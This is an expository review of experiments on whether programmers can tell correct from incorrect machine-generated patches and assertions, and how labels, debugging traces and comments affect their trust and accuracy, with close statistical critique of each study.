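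The experimenters told half of the participants that GenProg had made the repairs, and the other half that a human programmer called Bill had. They also varied what they called transparency. For some participants, the repair deleted the old lines. For others, it "commented them out", turning them into comments that the computer ignores but a person can still read. Each participant saw just one of the four combinations, so each group had only six people per combination.

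A commented-out line is transparent in this sense, but it shows only what the code used to be, not the reason for changing it. Participants could already see the old version on the other half of the screen, so deleting lines hid nothing from them.

After reviewing each repair, participants rated its trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and said whether they would use it. Transparency, meaning whether the old lines were deleted or commented out, had no significant effect on either answer or on review time, among students or professionals. With 12 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect.

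Students rated the repairs higher when they thought GenProg had made them (4.87) than when they thought Bill had (3.44, p = 0.035). The professionals' ratings didn't differ significantly, and the repairer's supposed name didn't significantly change how many repairs either group would use. Participants also answered four questions, on a scale from 1 to 5, about how willing they would be to rely on the repairer in future. They answered once before seeing any code and again at the end.

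| Group and named repairer | Willingness to rely, before | Willingness to rely, after |
|---|---|---|
| Students, "Bill" | 3.31 | 2.10 |
| Students, GenProg | 2.76 | 2.88 |
| Professionals, "Bill" | 3.38 | 1.83 |
| Professionals, GenProg | 2.73 | 2.46 |

Trust in Bill fell sharply in both groups, while trust in GenProg didn't change significantly. Ryan and colleagues suggest that people have firm expectations of how a human programmer writes code, and that GenProg's odd-looking edits violate them. Some participants may also have doubted that a human made these repairs. Either way, the result is a reason not to assume that a machine label always lowers trust, even though the label "language model" made students more likely to abandon a patch in the later experiment by Iannone and colleagues.

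The four-question scale's reliability, a measure of how well the answers agree with one another, was only 0.48 at the students' first rating, below the minimum of 0.7 that researchers usually look for. Because every repair came from GenProg and had passed its tests, the experiment also doesn't show whether a drop in trust was an overreaction to ugly code or a sensible response to a bad repair.

### Header comments and the source of the repair

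Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020), in *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, tried to correct one weakness of that design by giving Bill real human repairs. They recruited 51 programmers with an average of eight years' experience and randomly assigned each to one of four groups. Participants saw five repairs of the same C code, made either by GenProg or by humans, with or without comments in the code's headers (the blocks of text that introduce a section of code). Alarcon and colleagues expected comments to make people trust the repairs more and use them more often.

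Participants rated each repair on four questions about trustworthiness and chose "Use" or "Don't Use". They also completed a scale of trust intentions, meaning willingness to rely on the repairer, before and after the task. The figures below are estimated averages over the four repairs or, for trust intentions, over both ratings.

| Outcome | Human repairs | GenProg repairs | Effect of source | Effect of header comments |
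|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.02 | 3.95 | p = 0.002 | not significant |
| Trust intentions (1 to 5) | 3.15 | 2.54 | p < 0.01 | not significant |
| Would use the repair | 75.9% | 41.0% | p = 0.003 | not significant |

Comments had no detectable effect on any of the three outcomes, and their effect didn't depend on who had made the repair. The paper's test statistics correspond to p-values of roughly 0.25 to 0.32. This is weak evidence that comments do nothing, because they could have changed the share of people who would use the repairs by 15 percentage points without the experiment detecting it. The estimates of that share had standard errors of 7 and 8 points, and the comment groups were about the same size as the source groups.

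A null result was likely anyway because, as Alarcon and colleagues point out, the header comments described the program as a whole and predated the repairs. Neither Bill nor GenProg had written them, and they contained nothing about the change. The display took participants straight to the changed lines, so some may never have read the headers. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about comments that explain a patch.

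### The repair that the analysis left out

The table covers four repairs because Alarcon and colleagues dropped the fourth of the five from every analysis of the individual repairs. Everyone who saw the human version of that repair without header comments said they would use it, compared with 35.22% of those who saw it with comments. (The groups had about a dozen people each, and no group of that size can produce exactly 35.22%, so the figure may be a model's estimate or a misprint.)

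Alarcon and colleagues explain that this human repair only replaced one `if` statement and merged two lines into one, so participants probably decided it was safe. This explains the 100%, but not why so many people rejected the same small change when it had comments above it. A rate of exactly 100% also causes problems for the kind of regression they used, much as it makes z infinite, though they don't give this as a reason.

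With groups of about a dozen, a gap of 65 points would rarely arise by chance, even as the largest of several gaps. It is also in the opposite direction to the prediction that comments would make people more willing to use a repair. Including the fourth repair would probably have moved the estimated effect of comments towards rejection, so "no effect of comments" applies only to the repairs kept after the results were known. But an odd result on one repair is not good evidence that comments make reviewers more cautious.

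### Bias against machines, or good judgment?

Alarcon and colleagues attribute the large effect of source to a bias against automated repair. But participants who heard about Bill saw human code, while those who heard about GenProg saw GenProg's code, so the name and the code changed together. In the earlier study by Ryan and colleagues, which kept the code constant, the GenProg label did not significantly reduce trustworthiness ratings or use in either group.

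The written remarks also suggest that participants were reacting to the code. They made 171 negative remarks about the transparency or performance of GenProg's repairs, compared with 95 for the human repairs. Negative remarks about the repairer's reputation were rare and slightly more common for Bill. The label may still explain some of the gap, since trust intentions were lower for GenProg overall and participants gave their first rating before seeing any code.

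Whether the gap reflects bias or skill depends on whether the repairs were correct. Alarcon and colleagues chose bugs for which experts had rated similar GenProg patches as correct or at least viable, so they treated every patch as "100% reliable". They acknowledge later in the paper that some may have been overfitted. This concern is serious because the bugs came from ManyBugs, which overlaps with the benchmark in which Qi and colleagues found correct GenProg patches for only two of 105 bugs.

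If all the repairs were correct, participants accepted only 41% of GenProg's correct patches and wrongly rejected the rest. If instead the human repairs were correct and GenProg's were all wrong, H is 75.9%, the false acceptance rate F is 41%, and d′ is about 0.93. Reviewers would then have distinguished good patches from bad ones fairly well, and their supposed bias would be a reason to trust their judgment.

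Treating every patch as sound assumes that the second reading is false. It also leaves no incorrect patches on which to measure false acceptance, so even a large effect of comments on use of the patches could not have shown whether the comments improved judgment or just made people more willing to accept patches.

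## AutoSD, a test of debugging traces shown beside patches

Kang and colleagues showed programmers correct and incorrect patches, with or without the repair tool's own record of how it reached them, and asked whether each patch was correct. The GenProg experiments did not include this comparison, which is the closest thing to a direct test of whether explanations help reviewers. The results tentatively suggest that they do, and the effect doesn't seem to be just a greater readiness to accept patches. But the study had only 20 participants and 12 patches, and chance could explain much of the pattern.

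The experiment first appeared in a 2023 paper, and a longer version of the paper followed in *Empirical Software Engineering* in 2025. The main results are the same in both, but the journal version adds a significance test and the detail that ten people judged each patch.

### How AutoSD produces its explanation

AutoSD makes a language model imitate scientific debugging, a method that the computer scientist Andreas Zeller recommends to programmers. The programmer keeps a log of guesses about the bug and tests each one before changing the code. Kang and colleagues chose this method because even untrained programmers debug in roughly this way, so programmers should find the log easy to follow.

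The tool gives ChatGPT a description of the method, the faulty function, the failing test, the error message and any bug report. One of the real bugs in the experiment, BIP006, involved a web header with the value "Chunked", which the program mishandled because of the capital letter. AutoSD worked through it in these steps:

1. The model writes a hypothesis about what is wrong and where. For this bug, it pointed to the code that deals with the header.
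2. It predicts what a programmer would see if the hypothesis were true, such as an unexpected value at a certain line.
3. It writes an experiment to check the prediction. This can be a script that stops the program at that line and prints a value, or an edit to the code followed by another run of the failing test.
4. AutoSD runs the experiment and records the result as an observation. Here the debugger confirmed that the program was holding "Chunked" with a capital letter.
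5. The model concludes that the observation supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
6. The model writes the fix, which in this case added a call to `.lower()`, a function that converts text to lower case.

The first five steps can repeat up to three times. If the model concludes that it has found the fix, it stops early and adds a marker that debugging is finished. Before prompting the model for the fix, AutoSD deletes any rejected hypotheses from the model's instructions, because this produced better repairs. Reviewers can still see the rejected hypotheses.

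Only the observation comes from outside the model. To test how much it matters, Kang and colleagues had the model invent the debugger's output. The share of runs that produced a plausible patch fell from 73% to 63%, and the "finished" marker became misleading. Runs that ended with the marker were 12.4 percentage points more likely to produce a plausible patch when the observations were real, but 11 points less likely when they were invented.

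The model can still misread a real observation. On one benchmark, AutoSD fixed 76 bugs, while the same model given a plain request fixed 87. Nearly all of the gap came from a JavaScript compiler with deeply nested data, where the model seemed to have trouble judging whether its hypotheses were right.

A trace can also end with evidence that reassures reviewers without helping them judge the patch. The last experiment may edit the code, rerun the failing test and show that it now passes. Every patch in the human experiment made its failing test pass, including the incorrect ones, so reviewers couldn't use that result to tell correct patches from incorrect ones. The useful part of a trace is the evidence about the cause of the bug, such as the capital letter in "Chunked".

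### The human experiment

Kang and colleagues recruited eight undergraduates, six graduate students and six professional developers. The students had at least a year's experience with Python. The professionals had three to ten years of professional experience and worked at a software testing company, so they may have been more careful reviewers than most.

Six of the 12 patches were for real bugs from BugsInPy, a collection taken from Python projects, and the labels of these bugs begin with BIP. The other six were for bugs from Almost-Right HumanEval (ARHE), which Kang and colleagues built by taking correct solutions to short programming exercises and making a small change to each so that exactly one test failed. A typical change swapped a plus for a minus or deleted part of an `if` statement.

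Kang and colleagues divided the patches into two sets of six and gave each participant one set. Each source contributed two correct patches and one incorrect patch to each set. They judged correctness by comparing the patches with the original developers' fixes. They describe the bugs as a random sample from those where AutoSD's patch made the failing test pass. This condition is looser than passing every test, so some of the incorrect patches might never have reached a reviewer in practice.

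After a practice problem, participants had 30 to 40 minutes to judge their six patches, which appeared in random order. They saw the buggy code, the failing test and the patch, and for three of the six, chosen at random, they also saw AutoSD's trace. For each patch, they said whether it was correct (yes, no or unsure) and gave a short reason. If they had seen a trace, they also said whether it had helped.

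Participants first saw only a one-line summary of each hypothesis and could click on it to read the full reasoning. The summaries were green for supported hypotheses, red for rejected ones and yellow for undecided ones. A participant could take the colours as a verdict on the patch without reading the evidence. The experiment compared having a trace with having no explanation, so it can't show whether a trace works better than a plain summary of the change. Kang and colleagues argue that it should, because a trace contains real execution results, but they didn't test this on reviewers.

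### Results patch by patch

Participants were more accurate with explanations on seven patches, less accurate on two and equally accurate on three. Kang and colleagues name some of these patches, and readers can infer most of the others from the numbers of correct and incorrect patches.

| Patches | Number | Accuracy rose | Accuracy fell | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bug, correct patch | 4 | 3 | 1 (BIP003) | 0 |
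| Real bug, incorrect patch | 2 | 2 (BIP002, BIP004) | 0 | 0 |
| Exercise bug, correct patch | 4 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 2 or 3 |
| Exercise bug, incorrect patch | 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 (ARHE105) | 0 or 1 |
| All | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

(The paper doesn't label ARHE105 as incorrect, but participants who got it wrong had accepted AutoSD's reasoning. Accepting the patch is a mistake only if the patch is incorrect.)

Review times were similar with and without explanations. The difference wasn't significant for any patch, but so few people judged each one that only a very large difference could have reached significance. Participants rated the explanations as helpful for eight of the 12 patches. The experiment didn't measure participants' confidence in their answers, so it can't show whether explanations affected calibration.

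### Could chance explain the gains?

The abstract reports only the more favourable half of the data, the real bugs, where accuracy rose on five of six patches. On the exercise bugs, accuracy rose on two patches, fell on one and stayed the same on three, though these bugs may have been too easy to leave much room for improvement.

Twenty people judging six patches each gives 120 judgments, or about five per patch in each condition. The split wasn't always even. Kang and colleagues say that 75% of those who saw BIP006's explanation liked it, which fits three of four people, and that 16% liked BIP002's, which fits one of six. If so, only four people judged BIP002 without an explanation, and one different answer would have changed that group's accuracy by 25 percentage points.

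A rise or fall on a single patch means little, because groups this small often differ by chance. Suppose that explanations have no effect, that five people judge each patch in each condition, and that each person has a 60% chance of being right. The number of correct judgments would still differ between the two groups on about nine of the 12 patches, which is how many differed in the experiment. On about four of them, the gap would be two or more people.

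The direction of the changes is more informative. If explanations had no effect, accuracy would be equally likely to rise or fall on each of the nine patches where it changed. A split at least as uneven as seven to two, in either direction, would then happen 18% of the time (two-sided sign test, p = 0.18). The five-to-one split on the real bugs gives p = 0.22. Neither split is strong evidence of an effect, but the first result depends heavily on a single patch, since an eight-to-one split would have given p = 0.04.

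The journal version reports a more favourable test, in which explanations had a significant effect on accuracy (p < 0.05). Kang and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether scores in one group tend to be higher than in another. They don't give an exact p-value or average gain, or say whether the scores were individual answers or averages for each patch. If they were individual answers and the test was two-sided, the 60 judgments with explanations must have included roughly 11 more right answers than the 60 without. That gain of about 18 percentage points would be large enough to matter in practice.

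Both tests could be valid. The sign test discards information because it counts a small rise the same as a large one. A test on individual answers uses more of the data, but its result applies mainly to these 12 patches. A team deciding whether to adopt such a tool wants to know about other patches, and for that purpose the sample size is closer to 12 than to 120.

### Better judgment, readier acceptance or fewer "unsure" answers

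With explanations, accuracy rose on four or five of the eight correct patches and fell on one. It also rose on two or three of the four incorrect patches and fell on one. If explanations had only made participants readier to accept patches, accuracy would have risen on the correct ones but fallen on the incorrect ones. Kang and colleagues take the rises on BIP002 and BIP004 as a sign that participants weren't accepting explained patches blindly. Their reading is reasonable, but it relies on two patches and about 20 judgments.

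The results could also reflect how the study scored "unsure" answers. An answer counted as accurate only if it matched the patch's true status, so "unsure" was always counted as wrong. An explanation that made people more decisive could therefore raise accuracy on both correct and incorrect patches, even if their decisions were no better than before.

In a hypothetical example, ten people judge an incorrect patch without an explanation. Four reject it, two accept it and four are unsure, so accuracy is 40%. With an explanation, six reject it, three accept it and one is unsure. Accuracy rises to 60%, but two-thirds of those who commit to an answer are right in both cases. The false acceptance rate also rises, from 20% to 30%.

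Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and on BIP003 the explanation made people less decisive. But Kang and colleagues report only accuracy, not the counts of yes, no and unsure answers, so readers can't calculate d′ or tell how much discrimination improved, if at all.

### A bad explanation that helped

BIP002 shows how an explanation can expose a wrong patch. AutoSD's first hypothesis was that the program appended something in the wrong order. To test this, it set a breakpoint on a line that the failing test never reached, so the experiment produced no value. The model then began to suggest that the test was wrong instead of trying another line. It confirmed no hypothesis but still wrote a patch, which was plausible but incorrect.

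The explanation had little to do with the patch. This is likely whenever every hypothesis fails, because AutoSD deletes rejected hypotheses before requesting a fix. The reviewer then reads a record of failed hypotheses that played no direct part in producing the patch.

Only about one person in six found this explanation helpful, yet people who saw it judged the patch more accurately than people who didn't. Kang and colleagues suggest that the people who saw it could tell how weak the basis for the patch was and became rightly suspicious. Evidence that the tool had failed was enough to help them, even without a good explanation. People's ratings of an explanation can therefore be a poor guide to whether it improved their decisions.

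This kind of failure may be common in AutoSD's traces. Kang and colleagues examined 25 cases in which the tool had rejected all its hypotheses. In 13, it had tried to stop the program at lines that never ran. A reviewer can notice this without understanding the code, and can treat a row of summaries with no green as the same warning.

Other wrong explanations are harder to spot. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, discuss a bug in Jackson, a Java library for handling data. A function returned stored text without checking that there was any. One repair tool, ThinkRepair, explained that returning this text was the mistake, and wrote an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Another tool, ReInFix, correctly identified the missing check and fixed the bug. Nguyen Tung and colleagues argue that ThinkRepair's explanation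 reveals its flawed reasoning and so helps a developer dismiss the patch. That is true for a developer who already knows that the function should return the text, but anyone else would see a confident, coherent explanation of the wrong bug. The paper doesn't test whether such explanations help reviewers dismiss bad patches or mislead them.

Wrong explanations are common. Nguyen Tung and colleagues asked experienced programmers to label 1,756 explanations from three repair tools, and the programmers judged 69.3% incorrect. The rate ranged from 57.1% for ReInFix to 87.5% for ThinkRepair. The programmers could consult the developers' fix, which a reviewer doesn't have. The set also seems to include patches that failed their tests, so the rate is probably lower among patches that reach a reviewer.

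They propose detecting incorrect explanations automatically. Their tool, MetaReJ, makes altered copies of the faulty program, some with the same bug and some with a different one. It prompts the repair model to explain how to fix each copy, then to judge whether each explanation also applies to the original program. A consistent model should output yes for copies with the same bug and no for the others. If too many answers break this pattern, MetaReJ flags the original explanation as incorrect. On ReInFix, the most reliable of the three repair tools, MetaReJ caught half of the incorrect explanations and wrongly flagged 9% of the correct ones.

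The BIP002 result suggests that such a filter should be used with care, because hiding a bad explanation while still showing its patch would remove the clue that made reviewers suspicious. It would be safer to hide the patch as well, or to show the reviewer the warning.

### A convincing explanation that did harm, and one that caused doubt

Kang and colleagues report that participants who answered wrongly on ARHE105 had accepted AutoSD's reasoning "without significant scrutiny". This overreliance occurred on a short exercise with complete documentation, where checking the code against its description should have been fairly easy.

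Explanations misled people into accepting one of the four wrong patches. Kang and colleagues call this problem somewhat rare because it affected one patch out of 12, but the other eight patches were correct, so it couldn't have affected them. One in four isn't obviously rare, and four patches are too few to estimate the rate.

BIP002 and ARHE105 together suggest that how an explanation affects reviewers' judgment of a wrong patch depends on whether the explanation's faults are visible. AutoSD ran on a 2023 version of ChatGPT, which could fail in obvious ways. A more capable model might write fewer wrong patches but explain them more convincingly, so reviewers can't rely on bad explanations having visible faults.

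Accuracy also fell on BIP003, but for a different reason. The patch was correct, and participants who read the explanation became more cautious and said they needed more information, which counted as an error. This drop is less serious, because in a workplace asking for more information would take some time, whereas accepting the ARHE105 patch would leave a bug in the program.

### Students liked the traces more than professionals did

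More than half of the 14 students were satisfied with AutoSD, compared with one of the six professionals. Ten of the students said they missed the explanations when they didn't have them. Still, three of the six professionals agreed that explanations would be important in a repair tool, as did 70% of all participants.

Some students judged the patch themselves first and then compared their reasoning with AutoSD's. Others read the trace first to decide which code to examine, or used the debugger's values to work out how the bug happened. Reading the trace first saves effort if it points to the right place, but it could also steer the reader away from a problem that AutoSD missed. Kang and colleagues don't report whether either order led to better decisions.

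More than 90% of the students said the execution results increased their trust in the explanations. For AutoSD this trust has some basis, because the results come from actually running code, but real results can also accompany a wrong hypothesis.

The professionals found the traces too wordy and wanted them inside their usual programming tools. Their more basic objection, which one student shared, was that the traces weren't connected to what the software was supposed to do for its users, as set out in a specification or business rules. Without that connection, the professionals said, they would have to check an explanation rigorously, and even then it would have limited value.

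This objection matters because AutoSD starts from one failing test and looks for the cause of the failure. A trace can be entirely accurate and still leave out the requirement that the patch violates.

Kang and colleagues report satisfaction, but not accuracy, separately for students and professionals. The professionals made only 36 of the 120 judgments, 18 of them with explanations, so separate accuracy figures would have been very imprecise. The students approved of the traces and the professionals were dissatisfied, but neither reaction shows whether the traces helped them. On BIP002, for example, reviewers who saw the explanation made better decisions, though almost none of them liked it.

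### Later experiments

No later experiment seems to have repeated this test by randomly assigning written explanations of machine patches and measuring whether people could tell correct patches from incorrect ones. Repair studies rarely involve people. Iannone and colleagues cite a survey of 260 repair studies published up to 2018, fewer than 7% of which had human participants. According to Kang and colleagues, none of those human studies used explanations taken directly from a repair tool.

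Lamahewage, Cooray and colleagues (2025), in *Scholia*, compared types of explanation, but their reported results are about how easy the explanations are to understand. They started with SHAP, a general method that scores how much each part of a model's input contributed to its output. For a repair model, it can show which pieces of the buggy code most influenced the patch. Scholia turns these scores into a written explanation and a picture of how the buggy code changes into the patch. In a survey of 106 people, 68.9% agreed that the written version was easy to understand and 64.2% said the same of the picture, compared with 17.9% for the original SHAP output.

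Those differences are large, and an explanation can't improve reviewers' judgment if they don't understand it. But scores of this kind show what influenced the model, not whether the patch is right, and a model can base a wrong patch on the right line of code. Making the scores easier to read might help reviewers notice when a model has relied on something irrelevant, or it might just make the model's patches seem better justified.

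Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Why It's Correct*, did measure performance, using iFix, a tool that shows evidence from running programs instead of a written rationale. iFix groups similar candidate patches and displays a few varied ones side by side. A table below them shows the values the program computes at each relevant line, first with the buggy code and then with each patch.

One of their examples is a bug in Apache Commons Math, a Java library. A function multiplied the sizes of two samples, 1,500 each, and stored the result, 2,250,000, as an `int`, a type for whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647. A later line multiplied this by 3,001. The product, about 6.75 billion, was too large for an `int`, so it wrapped around to a negative number, and taking its square root gave an invalid result. A repair tool produced 33 plausible patches for this bug. The correct one stored the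 first product as a `double`, which can hold much larger numbers. Most of the others changed the formula in ways that happened to pass the test.

The table shows a negative value and an invalid square root for the buggy code, and ordinary numbers for every patch. These values reveal the cause of the bug, but they don't identify the correct patch, because all the patches remove the symptom. The programmer still has to work out that the formula was right and only the type was wrong. Like AutoSD's traces, the table helps someone who goes on to reason about what the code should do.

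Wang and colleagues tested iFix with 28 programmers, each of whom worked with iFix, with InPaFer and by hand. InPaFer is an earlier tool that asks questions about the program and removes patches that don't fit the answers.

| iFix compared with | Success rate | Time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting patches by hand | 40% higher | 36% lower | 50% higher |
| InPaFer | 8% higher | 33% lower | 20% higher |

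The gains over manual inspection are substantial, and people also finished much faster, unlike the participants in Kang and colleagues' experiment. Some of this may come from the grouping, which leaves fewer patches to read, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the runtime evidence. Confidence also rose more than success did in both comparisons. iFix may have made some people too sure of wrong choices, but we can't tell from averages, because most of the extra confidence could have come from people who chose correctly.

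Participants had to find a good fix among many candidates, so the success rate combines finding the right patch with rejecting the wrong ones. A reviewer who receives a single patch may have to conclude that it is wrong without a better one to compare it with.

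## An experiment with accurate and inaccurate comments on generated assertions

Kang and colleagues compared patches with and without explanations, but their reviewers saw only the traces that the tool happened to produce. Kaufman and colleagues deliberately varied the quality of the explanations. They asked 86 Python programmers whether machine-generated assertions were correct. Some assertions had accurate comments, some had inaccurate comments and the rest had none. Even accurate comments did not significantly improve the programmers' accuracy, and participants accepted about half of the incorrect assertions.

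### How an assertion resembles a patch

The assertions were postconditions, which state what must be true of a function's inputs and output whenever the function finishes normally. For a sorting function, a postcondition might require each number in the output to be at least as large as the one before. In Python, a programmer can write a postcondition as an `assert` statement, which stops the program with an error if the condition is false. Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that language models should turn a user's request into checkable statements like these, because people can no longer read all the code the models write.

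Judging an assertion is much like judging a patch. In both tasks, a person reads a few lines of machine-written code, compares them with a description of what the program should do, and decides whether they are right. Either can be wrong because of a single overlooked case.

But the participants had an easier starting point than most patch reviewers, because the experimenters told them to assume that the function was correct, leaving only the assertion in doubt. An assertion also has to do less than a patch, since it counts as correct if it never rejects a right output, however little it checks. As Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, an assertion consisting only of the word "true" is correct for every program.

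A wrong assertion eventually raises a false alarm when correct code violates it, while a wrong patch can stay in a program unnoticed. Tests could also catch the wrong assertions in this experiment, since Endres and colleagues had originally sorted correct assertions from incorrect ones by running them on test inputs. Incorrect patches that reach a reviewer have usually passed the tests, so their faults may be harder to see.

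### One function, two assertions, four comments

The paper's main example is a function called `common`, which takes two lists and returns the elements they share, sorted and without repeats. Participants saw the function, its written description and one of two assertions. With the variables renamed for readability, the assertions were:

```python
# Correct
assert all(x in first and x in second for x in result) \
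    and result == sorted(set(result))

# Incorrect
assert result == sorted([x for x in first
    if x in second and result.count(x) == 1])
```

The correct assertion requires the returned list to be sorted, without duplicates, and made up only of elements found in both input lists. It never rejects a correct answer, but it always accepts an empty list, even when the two input lists share elements. Lahiri describes a specification for the same task that has the same gap and that expert reviewers had labelled "strong".

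The incorrect assertion collects the values in the first list that also occur in the second, sorts them, and requires the result to match. If the first list contains a shared value twice, so does the collection. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the right answer is [1], but the assertion compares it with [1, 1] and raises an error. The last condition does not prevent this, because it counts how often a value occurs in the result, where each value occurs only once anyway.

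The incorrect assertion passes both worked examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated value in its first list. A participant who tried only those examples would have concluded that the assertion was right.

The paper prints these four comments for the correct assertion, paraphrased here:

| Type of comment | What the comment requires | Compared with the assertion |
|---|---|---|
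| Exact | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted with no repeats | Equivalent |
| Over-specified | The same, and each element occurs exactly once in each list | Stricter |
| Under-specified | Every returned element is in both lists, and the result is sorted | Looser, because it allows repeats |
| Incorrect | The result contains all the elements that the lists share | Adds a condition and omits others |

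These labels describe how well a comment matches the assertion, not the function. The "incorrect" comment is true of the function, which returns all the shared elements, but the assertion doesn't check for that.

### The design

Kaufman and colleagues took their assertions from the collection that Endres and colleagues had generated with GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for 164 short Python exercises. They kept 26 functions that had one correct and one incorrect assertion, leaving out assertions that were trivial, very long or not valid Python. The collection already included many of the comments, and GPT-3.5-turbo wrote candidates for the missing types. Each of the 52 assertions appeared with each type of comment and with none, which made 260 items.

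The researchers recruited through mailing lists and Slack channels at three large American universities, and through contacts at software companies. They kept 86 of 106 submissions after excluding people who failed attention checks. About two thirds of these participants were professional developers. Each participant judged ten items, balanced between correct and incorrect assertions and across the five comment conditions. For each item, they said whether the assertion was correct, rated how completely it captured the function's behaviour, and rated their confidence from 0 to 5.

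If every participant had answered ten items, there would have been 860 responses, but the paper reports only 737, so some participants must have answered fewer. The researchers dropped 18 responses that took less than 20 seconds, which left 719, or roughly 144 per comment condition.

The researchers registered in advance their predictions that comments would improve accuracy and that the size of the improvement would depend on the comments' quality. They added the comparison between correct and incorrect assertions as a research question only after early analysis showed a surprisingly large difference, so that comparison is exploratory. For both questions they used mixed-effects models, which are regressions that allow for some people being better judges and some items being harder. An ordinary regression would treat ten answers from one person as if they came from ten different people.

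### Half of the incorrect assertions got through

Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions as correct, but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones as incorrect (p < 0.001). They could still tell the two apart to some extent, even though 49.0% is close to chance, because they accepted incorrect assertions less often (51.0%) than correct ones. Pooling everyone's answers gives a d′ of about 0.6 and a c of about −0.3, which means weak discrimination and a moderate lean towards accepting. Papotti and colleagues' students discriminated about as weakly between security patches, but leaned strongly towards rejecting them.

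Average confidence stayed between 3.98 and 4.14 regardless of whether the assertion was correct or the answer was right. Programming experience, Python skill and practice at writing assertions didn't predict accuracy either.

Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that finding a fault in a logical statement may take more mental effort than confirming it. The same pattern appeared before language models wrote assertions. In *Understanding User Understanding* (2012), Staats, Hong and colleagues asked 30 students at two South Korean universities to judge rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from runs of Java programs. The students misjudged, on average, 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct rules and 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect ones, depending on the program and the university. So the pattern doesn't depend on the fluency or reputation of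 language models. However, most of Daikon's rules were correct, so it was reasonable to lean towards accepting them, whereas only half of the assertions in the newer experiment were correct.

A tendency to accept assertions would produce the same gap in accuracy even if faults were no harder to see than merits, so the gap alone doesn't support the suggestion about mental effort. The paper's separate results for five functions show that some verdicts depended little on whether the assertion was correct.

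| Function | Accepted the correct assertion | Accepted the incorrect assertion |
|---|---|---|
| `common` | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| `has_close_elements` | 76.9% | 82.4% |
| `match_parens` | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| `choose_num` | 61.1% | 40.0% |
| `any_int` | 82.4% | 25.0% |

For the first three functions, participants accepted the correct and incorrect assertions at almost the same rate. They approved nearly everything for `common` and rejected nearly everything for `match_parens`. Something other than correctness must have determined their verdicts, perhaps how closely the code seemed to resemble the description. These three are extreme cases, because the researchers picked them for the large gap between accuracy on the correct and incorrect assertions. Each percentage also seems to be based on fewer than 20 people. For `any_int`, participants were good at telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

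The completeness ratings were a little more encouraging. For the correct assertions, Endres and colleagues had measured completeness by counting how many faulty versions of the function each assertion caught. Participants' ratings had a positive correlation with that measure, but of only 0.18. Participants also rated correct assertions as more complete than incorrect ones, 2.66 against 2.35 on average. Kaufman and colleagues infer that people can sense which specifications are stronger even when they miss a logical error. But some of the 0.31 difference could come from participants who spotted the error and lowered their rating.

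The ability to judge whether assertions are complete would be useful with newer models. *POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tested GPT-5 and four other models on 420 functions from real projects. GPT-5 did best on completeness, yet its assertions were both correct and complete, meaning they caught every planted fault, for at most 17% of the Python functions and 43% of the Java ones. For most of the five models, fewer than half of the correct sets of assertions were complete. Reviewers will often have to notice what an assertion fails to check, a skill the experiment's main question didn't test.

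### What the comments changed

The paper reports several effects of comments, and they don't all use the same baseline.

| Comparison | Outcome | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, including exact ones, against no comment | Accuracy | No significant difference | p > 0.1 |
| Under-specified against exact comments | Accuracy | Lower, with an odds ratio of 0.58 | p = 0.037 |
| Under-specified comments against no comment | Accuracy | 54.3% against 62.7% | Descriptive only |
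| Under-specified comments against no comment | Confidence | 4.25 against 3.99 | p = 0.005 |
| All five conditions | Response time | 94.3 seconds with no comment, 105.3 to 114.5 with one | p = 0.022 |

The abstract reports that low-quality explanations could impair accuracy "while simultaneously increasing developer confidence". But accuracy fell relative to exact comments, while confidence rose relative to no comment, and no single comparison shows both effects with statistical support. Accuracy was 54.3% with under-specified comments and 62.7% with none. With about 144 responses in each condition, a simple test of that difference gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the experiment doesn't establish that an under-specified comment is worse than none.

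"Low-quality" is also too broad a term. The experiment tested three kinds of inaccurate comment, and the paper reports a significant loss of accuracy for only one. Comments in the "incorrect" category, which both added and omitted conditions, had no reported effect on accuracy.

Kaufman and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons. They argue that they used only three regressions for each main question, and that each regression estimates all its effects together. But every effect in a regression still has its own chance of being a false positive. Exact comments alone can be compared with three other types of comment. A Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, would raise 0.037 to 0.11. The result for confidence is more robust, since correcting for the four possible comparisons between a type of comment and no comment would raise its p-value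 only from 0.005 to 0.02.

The experiment also does not rule out a modest benefit from exact comments, though it makes a large one unlikely. Applying the odds ratio to the 54.3% suggests that participants were right about 67% of the time with exact comments, four or five percentage points more than with no comments. A difference between two conditions would have to reach about 11 points to be significant.

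### Did comments make people accept more?

The effect of comments on accuracy did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect assertions, so there was no sign that comments simply made people more willing to accept assertions. But the test was imprecise. If comments raised acceptance of both kinds by ten points, as in outcome B in the opening section, accuracy would rise by ten points on correct assertions and fall by ten on incorrect ones, a difference of 20 points. When exact comments are compared with no comments, the difference would have to be about 22 points to reach significance.

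Another experiment, *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025), did find that comments increase the use of AI-generated code. In it, 173 programmers attempted a JavaScript problem alone, then could revise their code after seeing a ChatGPT solution with or without comments. Those who saw comments submitted code that was more similar to ChatGPT's, whatever their expertise, by a measure that ignored the comments themselves. Every ChatGPT solution was correct, so the extra adoption could reflect either better understanding or a general readiness to accept commented code.

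The definitions of the comment types allow a more specific check, which is to work out how participants would respond if they read the comment and ignored the assertion. An under-specified comment requires less than its assertion, so it is always true of the function when the assertion is correct. Participants would accept all of these correct assertions, along with any incorrect ones whose comments omitted the faulty condition. An over-specified comment requires everything its assertion does and more, so it is always false of the function when the assertion is incorrect. Participants would reject all of these incorrect assertions, along with some correct ones that had over-specified comments.

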